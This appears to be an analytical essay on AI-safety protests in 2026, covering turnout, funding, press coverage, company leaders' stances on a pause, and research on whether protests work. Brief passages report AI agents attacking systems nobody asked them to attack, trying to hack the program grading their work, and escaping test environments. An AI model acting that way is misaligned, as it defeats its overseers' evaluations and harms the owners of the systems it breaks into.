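The most repeated warning was of a 10% chance of extinction, but accounts of it differ. According to IBTimes UK, Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, said he personally saw a greater than 10% chance that AI could "kill all humans" within the next decade. Foot describes a much more alarming risk, a 10% chance by the end of the decade, which was little more than four years away. Foot may have combined Hubinger's percentage with Coxon's deadline, since Miller summarised Coxon as saying that researchers feared the end could come by 2030.

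The insiders' warnings seem to have been the main cause of the surge. Miller said everything had changed "suddenly last week" and named Coxon. Campaigners had been making similar claims for three years, but a man who has just quit his job at an AI company is harder to accuse of promoting its products.

The hacking stories probably made these warnings more believable. Anthropic had already admitted in July that its models had broken into real systems, and Miller doesn't suggest that this caused anything like the September rush, so break-ins alone may not have been enough to cause it. But the new reports appeared in the same fortnight as the warnings, and nobody can cleanly separate their effects. Miller drew on both when he described a swarm of agents taking down power stations.

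Fear for jobs had been building for much longer than the week in which so many people joined, so it can't explain the sudden rise, though it may have made people readier to listen. Huck cites a survey in which 35% of graduates thought AI threatened their career prospects. Huck also reported large job cuts in October, after the surge began, which could have increased turnout in November.

The surge didn't immediately produce a large march in San Francisco. On Friday 18 September, a "small but vocal contingent" went to OpenAI's and Anthropic's offices to demand an emergency response to the AI race. The quote is from *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026), a hostile post on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection. A sympathetic witness might have described the turnout more generously. The protest was also on a weekday, unlike the July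 march.

### The marches of November and December

Campaigners planned protests in several countries for Saturday 14 November. Stop AI, the group that had blockaded OpenAI, called for action in a number of cities. PauseAI's French chapter announced a march in Paris for the same day, from the American embassy to the Chinese one, to demand an international treaty. Boero (2026), in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*, notes that the route was symbolic. It was also a good answer to the complaint that campaigners ask only Western companies to stop.

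A week later PauseAI UK held its March Against AI Extinction, from the BBC's headquarters in central London to Downing Street. *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, a report in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS, says that nearly 1,000 people came, most of them young. They wanted an international treaty to pause the training of the most advanced models, and binding rules for later development. One marcher compared this with the worldwide ban on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. That ban is an encouraging precedent for cooperation, but CFC manufacturers could switch to other chemicals, while an AI company that wants to build superintelligence has no obvious substitute.

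Mills also gives around 1,000. Both numbers are round and may come from PauseAI. Even if only 700 people attended, the march would have been more than twice as big as February's.

On 5 December, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion led hundreds of people along much the same route. Mills describes giant satirical heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg at the front. Data centres and their electricity use were a major theme. Kumar (2026) says in *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం*, a report for an Indian news site, that the marchers were also worried about losing jobs and growing inequality. Duncan McCann, technology lead at the legal campaign group Good Law Project, joined them. The police had reported no arrests by mid-afternoon.

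Mills writes for a small AI news site, so the estimate of "hundreds" may be inaccurate. Going by that estimate, the December march was probably smaller than PauseAI's, but it could have been smaller or larger than the King's Cross march.

| Date in 2026 | Place | Organiser | Main demand | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | OpenAI, San Francisco | QuitGPT | No military or surveillance AI | About 36 |
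| 21 March (planned date) | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Pause if rivals do | About 150 |
| 11 July | OpenAI to Anthropic, San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Pause if rivals do | Low hundreds |
| 15 or 16 September | Downing Street, London | PauseAI UK | Don't build the next generation of AI | Unclear |
| 18 September | OpenAI and Anthropic, San Francisco | Unclear | Emergency response to the AI race | A "small" group |
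| 14 November (planned) | Paris | PauseAI's French chapter | International treaty | Unclear |
| 14 November (planned) | Several cities | Stop AI | Permanent ban on superintelligence | Unclear |
| 21 November | BBC to Downing Street, London | PauseAI UK | Treaty to pause frontier AI | About 1,000 |
| 5 December | BBC to Downing Street, London | Pull the Plug, Extinction Rebellion | Regulation and democratic control | Hundreds |

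The November turnout also shows how few of the people who sign up to a campaign will march for it. "Tens of thousands" means at least 20,000 new supporters, so at most one in 20 of them were among the 1,000 marchers. Many of the marchers had surely supported PauseAI before September, so the real proportion was lower. Some of the new supporters presumably lived too far away, and others may only have filled in a form.

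### Why did the February partners march separately?

PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug led separate marches two weeks apart. Neither seems to have explained why in public, and there is no good evidence that they had quarrelled.

PauseAI UK had been planning its own big protest since soon after King's Cross. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, Miller wrote that he wanted to hold another London conference and use it to recruit for a protest "at least twice as large" as the February march. He described this as a PauseAI project and mentioned no partner. He had also said people could fairly object to counting the whole February crowd as PauseAI's, since it was a joint protest. A march under PauseAI's name alone would avoid that objection and keep its message separate, as Miller had wanted.

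Pull the Plug had its own reasons to want a separate event. On its sign-up page, it complained about copyright, misinformation, invasions of privacy, and harm to women, racialised people and trans people, but not about extinction. A march with "extinction" in its title would have been a poor fit for those complaints. Pull the Plug also had a new partner, Extinction Rebellion, and one of Extinction Rebellion's volunteers had written warmly about the King's Cross march.

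It is harder to tell whether either group supported the other's march. Despite its open invitation to other organisations, Pull The Plug promoted only its own events on its home page and didn't mention PauseAI. A few people may well have gone to both marches. The shared route doesn't prove that the groups coordinated, because many London demonstrations start near the BBC and end in Whitehall.

PauseAI was now addressing the government, as Pull the Plug had in February, although the two groups still wanted different things from it. After its march, Pull the Plug planned another people's assembly, this time to discuss the results of what it called the UK's first major citizens' assembly on AI.

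### Does attendance double every seven months?

Miller wrote in *One year of PauseAI UK* that attendance at the group's protests had doubled about every seven months. If that continued, the size of a later protest would be:

people = starting number × 2^(months ÷ 7)

The November march came 8.7 months after King's Cross. Starting from 300 people, the formula predicts about 710. Around 1,000 came, which implies a doubling time of five months. This estimate is sensitive to errors in the counts. If only 700 people had come in November, the doubling time would have been about seven months. If the crowd grew from 200 in February to 1,000 in November, the doubling time was less than four months.

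The rule is much less accurate when applied from PauseAI UK's first protest, which two people attended in May 2023. Doubling every seven months from then would have produced only about 50 people at King's Cross. The next table shows how much the result depends on the starting point. The last column counts only half of the February crowd because PauseAI shared that march with Pull the Plug.

| Starting protest | People | Doubling time if 300 came in February 2026 | Doubling time if 150 came for PauseAI |
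|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, May 2023 | 2 | 4.6 months | 5.3 months |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 20 | 7.1 months | 9.6 months |
| Parliament Square, February 2025 | 20 | 3.2 months | 4.3 months |
| Google DeepMind, June 2025 | 75 | 4.0 months | 8.0 months |

Miller probably started with Bletchley, because that gives almost exactly his figure. But a curve drawn from Bletchley to King's Cross fits the protests in between badly. It predicts about 90 people in February 2025, when around 20 came, and about 140 in June 2025, when the highest estimate was 75. PauseAI UK's protests hardly grew for 15 months and then grew very quickly.

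The commenter who questioned these figures was evidently Trazzi, the organiser of the San Francisco marches, whose film PauseAI UK had shown in Parliament. He counted only people asking for a pause and got 20, 20, 40 and 150 at four protests over about two and a half years. He thought this was "not clearly" a doubling every seven months. Miller called his points "basically valid" and said nobody should take seven months seriously as a specific number. Miller's main claim was that the protests were growing at an accelerating rate. The November march supports that, especially since PauseAI no longer had Pull the Plug to help bring in marchers.

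Such a curve also depends on which protests it includes. Miller called the small protest of February 2025 an anomaly because he had put so little work into it. But if turnout depends on his effort, the curve reflects that effort as well as public concern. The emergency protest in September 2026 raises the same problem, because the organisers had only days to prepare. Campaigners will get a smoother curve if they plot only the big marches they spent months planning.

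Miller explains the growth by proposing that people need different amounts of evidence before they worry about superhuman AI. He imagines them spread along a bell curve, with a few who worry early, a large middle group, and a few whom almost nothing would convince. As AI improves, more people see enough evidence to worry. Their number would grow very fast at first and more slowly later. For example, AI's progress might move the line between worried and unworried people by half a standard deviation, the usual unit of spread on a bell curve. Near the thin end, that could raise the worried share from 0.003% of the population to 0.023%, about seven times as many. Near the middle, the same step would raise it from 31% to 50%, about 1.6 times as many.

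The speaker at the San Francisco march described a different mechanism, in which people bring friends, who then bring their own friends. That growth can also look exponential until everyone in the group has asked everyone they know. Neither mechanism explains a jump in a single week, which is why the September news matters so much. Nor does either explain how people go from worrying to marching.

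The difference matters because PauseAI UK hopes a million people will eventually march on Westminster. From 1,000, that would take ten more doublings, or almost six years if each took seven months. Miller didn't expect steady growth to be enough. He imagined a serious AI disaster would suddenly bring out millions of people, and the prime minister would then have to start negotiating a pause.

Trazzi put the chance of this at about 0.5%. He multiplied a 50% chance that the doubling continues by a 10% chance of a big enough disaster and a 10% chance that the government then acts. Miller replied that the last two were connected, because a government would be much more likely to act after a disaster. He put the chance of a disaster at 30% and called the chance of the government acting "fairly high". If that means 50%, the overall chance rises to 7.5%. Both figures are guesses, and the gap between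 them comes mostly from different views about how governments behave in a crisis, which can't be settled with attendance figures.

### Are the protests manufactured?

One accusation from critics is that AI companies exaggerate the danger of their products to advertise them. Foot reports that some sceptics saw the September warnings as a marketing ploy, or as brinkmanship between America and China. Miller said it was "totally understandable" that people might suspect a stunt, but that many leading scientists took the risk seriously. The protesters could be sincere even if Miller is wrong about the risk.

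Eastman calls the panic itself "manufactured". In its strongest form, this accusation would mean that a hidden sponsor was directing the protests while pretending that ordinary people had started them. The T-shirts and marching robots in her headline are weak evidence of that. They show that somebody planned the event and spent some money, which is true of most marches.

PauseAI says it has received about $600,000 since it began in 2023, an average of less than $200,000 a year. PauseAI UK, which runs on about £100,000 a year, published a breakdown of its costs for potential donors. Pull the Plug raises money through a crowdfunding page and asked people to pay what they could for buses to the December march. These groups could hardly have hired a thousand protesters. But the totals come from the groups themselves and don't show who the donors are, so a few wealthy people could still have a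 lot of influence.

Less is known about Stop the AI Race. Sloan enjoyed the marching band in July but wondered who had paid for it. A rich donor might have, or the musicians might have played for free. The March speaker's account is better evidence about the crowd. If nearly everyone came because of a friend, the organisers had reached a narrow social circle but hadn't needed to pay strangers to march.

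Much more money was going into politics than into street protests. By early March, political committees that favour the AI industry had raised almost $200 million, according to Platformer, more than double the total for groups that want regulation. The pro-regulation groups may still have had tens of millions of dollars, so concern about AI has some wealthy backers, but nobody has shown that their money paid for the marches.

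## Did the march change anything?

Some of what the marchers wanted has since happened, but there is little evidence that the march caused it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has accepted something very close to PauseAI's demand, and the British prime minister has called for global safeguards on AI. Both had more pressing reasons to do so than a march of 300 people nine months earlier.

### What the organisers expected

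Before the march, PauseAI told supporters that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic "should only need a bit more pressure" and that it "shouldn't take too long to get the next win". Its press release on the day described such promises as a first step towards binding international regulation. Joseph Miller told Transformer that the march would be "tiny compared to what comes next", and attendance had roughly tripled by November.

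Maxime Fournes had less faith in pressuring companies. He preferred to discourage people from working for them and to encourage whistleblowers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) has since given this approach some support, presumably unintentionally. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He writes that after a few candidates have done so, the other companies become much more interested in the same practice.

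If a few job candidates can have that effect, a campaign that changes candidates' minds could matter a lot. But Amodei's candidates all went to work for an AI company, and Fournes wants people to leave the industry. Making AI work seem shameful might also drive away the most conscientious people first. Nobody has shown that applications to AI companies fell after the march, or that anyone resigned because of it.

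### Press coverage

The march got quite a lot of attention for its size. PauseAI UK lists MIT Technology Review, The Independent and The Wall Street Journal among the outlets that covered it, though it doesn't say how prominently. Most small protests get no coverage. *Images of Protest* (McCarthy, McPhail and Smith, 1996) compared police records of demonstrations in Washington with reports in two newspapers and on three television networks, and found that the best predictors of coverage were the size of the crowd and whether the subject was already in the news. The King's Cross crowd was small, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had kept AI in the headlines all week.

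PauseAI had less success in getting its demand across. Transformer opened with Fournes's remarks about the crowd's different concerns and treated the coalition as the main news. It explained Pull the Plug's citizens' assemblies and doubted that they would have much influence, but did not mention the promise that PauseAI wanted from Sam Altman and other company heads.

Other coverage emphasised different points. MLex, a regulatory news service, led with the joint appeal to the government for safeguards and democratic control, and Evans began with how miserable he felt. Extinction Rebellion UK's volunteer titled her account "A pause before we build", but she meant a pause for public discussion. Real Media did report that Demis Hassabis supported a pause in principle, but warned that market forces would still win "unless real pressure comes from somewhere".

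The war with Iran, which began the same day, must have taken up news space that could have gone to the march. There is good evidence that big stories crowd out smaller ones. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) examined about 5,000 natural disasters and found that the American government was less likely to send help if a disaster coincided with something like the Olympic Games, which had nothing to do with how badly people needed it. The war probably reduced coverage of the march most in daily newspapers and television bulletins, while specialist publications such as Transformer could run their reports days later.

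The publicity didn't quickly solve PauseAI UK's money problem. In June, the last month of its promised funding, Miller said individuals had given about £5,000 since his appeal, a twentieth of what the group needed each year. The group was still organising marches in November, so it evidently found more money.

### Have Altman and Amodei backed a pause?

OpenAI declined to comment on the march. Its position started to change noticeably in September. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman told a staff meeting he might try to coordinate a voluntary safety pause with rival companies.

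The same month, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with much the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Altman backed the proposal on 12 September and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators.

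Neither man offered to stop. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman* that Altman made the same distinction two days after endorsing Amodei's plan. He said OpenAI now wrote "safety cases", detailed arguments that something is safe enough, before training runs it expected to increase a model's abilities significantly. He also said OpenAI could start this work without new legislation or an exemption from antitrust law. Amodei had asked Washington for such an exemption so that companies could coordinate a slowdown.

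In November Amodei seemed to reject PauseAI's demand outright. He wrote in his second essay that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable". He thought that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology would bring great benefits, and that companies could build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Days later, on 6 December, he gave a different answer. He wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause alone, but that if there were "a truly global, verifiable pause that included China", then "yes, we should do it". International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) quotes the post at length. The table compares both statements with what PauseAI had asked for.

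| | PauseAI's demand | Amodei's November essay | Amodei's December post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would frontier development stop? | Yes | No, it would slow down | Yes |
| Who would take part? | Every company and country | Democracies first, with an attempt to involve China | The whole world, including China |
| Who would check? | Independent auditors | Outside evaluators inside each company | Unspecified, but the pause must be "verifiable" |
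| What would bind them? | An international treaty | Legislation, plus coordination with China | Unspecified |

The December post meets PauseAI's demand in substance. Amodei didn't mention auditors or a treaty, but it is hard to imagine a verifiable global pause without something like both. PauseAI could fairly say that two of the three company heads it cared most about had accepted a pause in principle, and Amodei's "yes" was firmer than Hassabis's "I think so".

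The post is harder to reconcile with the essay. Including China in a pause would address his worry about authoritarian states, but a global pause would still delay the benefits, and he hadn't said he had stopped believing companies could build AI safely. He may have been thinking only of pauses by one company or country when he wrote the essay. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), he also thought a global pause could give researchers at least an extra year or two to work on safety, which is a good reason for even a fairly optimistic person to want one.

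Amodei thought the chances of a global pause were "very low" and that a long one would be particularly hard to sustain. He considered a general slowdown more realistic, in which democracies would regulate their own companies while export controls on chips and tighter security at AI companies held China back. China might also slow its own development because the Communist Party saw AI as a political threat. He had therefore accepted PauseAI's demand for slower development, but not its plan for a pause that lasts until developers can show that their models are safe.

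Altman doesn't appear to have publicly made the same conditional promise. He discussed a voluntary pause with staff, which comes close, but PauseAI wanted a public statement. According to an International Business Times headline in early December, he backed limits on AI's capabilities, which could mean much less than a pause.

Governments showed little sign of taking up Amodei's offer. The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026) reports that President Trump had rejected calls for a pause because he thought restrictions would give China an advantage. Asked about Amodei's post, China's foreign ministry called for "genuine multilateralism" and a global framework to keep AI under control, but didn't commit China to a pause. Wright's complaint about Hassabis therefore applies to Amodei too, since Amodei was unlikely to have to keep his promise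 soon.

Anthropic had already announced a 14-day wait before using new models to help build their successors, but some critics were unimpressed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argued that Anthropic was still racing to build superintelligence to set a good example, and that the example was "woefully inadequate" anyway. He did support several of Amodei's proposals, including letting American states pass stricter laws than the federal government.

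### Why did the companies change their minds?

Amodei gave two reasons in September, and neither was a protest. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he feared it would advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program grading their work. Amodei worried that a similar swarm, with the abilities he expected within 6 to 12 months, could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

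Company heads wouldn't necessarily admit that protesters had influenced them. But Amodei also wrote that pausing had made little sense in 2023, when PauseAI started, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them, and in his view the technology had since changed.

Pressure from inside the industry is another likely cause. Siddiqui attributes OpenAI's new caution to former researchers' warnings, resignations and disclosures about agents escaping from test environments. CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* reports that employees, like many protesters, had asked for a slowdown. OpenAI was also short of computing power and had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, so slowing down may have suited it commercially.

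This supports Fournes's belief that insiders matter more than lobbying, but it doesn't show that he had influenced any of them. Few of the companies' staff saw the King's Cross march, and the march didn't go to Anthropic.

Even if protests did influence Amodei, other protesters have a better claim to the credit. Michaël Trazzi's group, Stop the AI Race, marched to Anthropic's headquarters in July with almost the same demand, and Guido Reichstadter had held his hunger strike there in 2025. At most, the King's Cross march may have helped make the idea of a conditional pause familiar, so that a company head who wanted to sound cautious already had a suitable promise to make. This is plausible but very hard to test.

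### Parliament and the prime minister

In September, more than 70 MPs and peers urged Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister since the march, to support restrictions on superintelligence. International Business Times UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026) links their appeal to an Anthropic researcher's warning about extinction.

Support in Parliament was already substantial before the march, so the number of supportive politicians isn't evidence that the march won many over. More than 60 politicians signed PauseAI's letter about Google DeepMind in August 2025. That December, The Guardian reported that more than 100 parliamentarians supported a campaign by another group, Control AI, for binding rules on the most powerful systems. PauseAI UK also proposed a parliamentary debate on AI safety that month, sent every MP a briefing and drafted some of the speeches.

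On 30 November, Burnham told the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the heads of other House of Commons committees, that the world was nearing a "tipping point" and that AI could outpace human oversight. According to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026), he proposed four safeguards and wanted countries to work towards a "Manchester Compact" ahead of the 2027 G20 summit in Manchester. A compact sounds looser than the treaty PauseAI wants, and safeguards needn't include a pause.

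PauseAI had marched to Downing Street nine days before Burnham spoke, which makes that protest a more likely influence than the February march. But governments rarely come up with an international proposal in nine days, and Britain's turn to host the G20 gave him an obvious reason to make one.

Britain still doesn't appear to have a general law on AI, and Pull the Plug was still marching for regulation in December. Ministers did change one policy soon after the King's Cross march, dropping their preference for the copyright opt-out plan in March. The timing was a coincidence, because a 2025 law had required them to report on copyright and AI by 18 March.

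PauseAI UK also lobbied for smaller changes. It wanted to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill so that the AI Security Institute would hear about cyberattacks that used AI in new ways. It also campaigned for a law to make developers liable for harm done with their AI. A small group is much more likely to win an amendment to a bill than a global treaty, because a few sympathetic MPs and one willing minister might be enough. It is unclear whether either effort succeeded.

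### Did Pull the Plug get its citizens' assembly?

Pull The Plug had threatened to set up a citizens' assembly itself if ministers refused. By December, what the group called "the UK's first major citizens' assembly on AI" had taken place. It is unclear who ran it, how they chose the members or what the members recommended, so it is hard to judge how well it reflected informed public opinion. There is also no sign that ministers had agreed to carry out its recommendations, which was the most important part of the February demand.

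The assembly may have been the largest of its kind in Britain, but it was probably not the first. In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI and data on society, recruited 50 members of the public to consider facial recognition and similar technology. They asked for stronger laws and independent oversight, but more than five years later Britain still had no specific law on police facial recognition. In 2023 a "People's Panel" of 11 members followed the events around the Bletchley Park summit and wrote recommendations. Ministers hadn't promised to act on either group's advice, so Pull the Plug has good reason to insist on binding assemblies.

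### Do protests work?

The effect of a protest is difficult to measure because people tend to protest where and when opinion is already moving their way. The best-known solution uses the weather. On 15 April 2009, supporters of the Tea Party, an American movement against taxes and government spending, held more than 500 rallies. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), by Madestam, Shoag, Veuger and Yanagizawa-Drott, compared counties where it rained that day with counties that had been just as likely to get rain but stayed dry. The rain kept some people at home, and one wet day had no other obvious way to affect an election the following year.

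Counties where it didn't rain on the day of the Tea Party rallies had bigger turnouts and, afterwards, stronger local Tea Party groups. They also gave Republicans more votes in the 2010 elections, roughly 7 to 14 for each extra protester, and their members of Congress voted more conservatively. Because the rain was unrelated to local politics, this is strong evidence that the rallies themselves had an effect.

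At the same rate, 300 marchers would produce between 2,100 and 4,200 votes, or about three to six in each British constituency. Even that is probably too high for the King's Cross march, because Tea Party supporters could vote for Republicans who shared their aims, while PauseAI is non-partisan and no major British party was offering a pause. The size of the crowd is a less serious problem than it might seem, because the average Tea Party rally drew only about a thousand people. But hundreds of those rallies took place on the same day, and many left behind a local group that kept campaigning.

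Other research is much less encouraging. In *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (2024), Gethin and Pons examined 14 American protest movements between 2017 and 2022. They tracked internet searches, social media and frequent opinion surveys before and after each movement began, and compared places with more and fewer protesters. The protests increased online searches and discussion but had almost no effect on people's opinions or votes. The one clear exception was the Black Lives Matter protests after the murder of George Floyd in 2020.

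The Tea Party result may therefore be unusual. Researchers also have more reason to study famous movements, and some are famous because they succeeded. If even very large protests usually don't change public opinion, a march of 300 people probably had no measurable effect on the British public.

Tactics can also matter. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow used rainfall in April 1968 to study the unrest after the murder of Martin Luther King. He estimated that violent protests moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, while peaceful civil rights protests earlier in the decade had helped the Democrats. Given these findings, PauseAI's strict rules against violence look sensible.

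Disruption without violence may increase support for more moderate groups in the same movement. Social Change Lab surveyed the same 1,415 British people before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted the M25 motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. But the survey had no control group, so other news might explain some of the change. PauseAI might similarly benefit from looking reasonable beside Stop AI.

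Social Change Lab found more recently that autonomous weapons are the subject most likely to make people see AI as a threat, but this finding is harder to use. Transformer gave no figures, so it isn't clear how far ahead of jobs or deepfakes weapons were. Being alarmed by a weapon also doesn't necessarily make someone favour a pause. A person might want the army to stop using AI to choose targets but still be happy for OpenAI to build a better chatbot.

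Extinction Rebellion popularised another finding, by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, that campaigns hardly ever failed once 3.5% of the population was actively taking part. In Britain that would be about 2.4 million people, which is 8,000 times the King's Cross crowd and more than twice the million that PauseAI UK hopes for. But the figure comes mostly from attempts to overthrow governments or win independence, which need far more support than a new law on AI. PauseAI UK's best claim so far to have influenced a company concerns the testing of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and rests on an open letter with just over 60 signatures.
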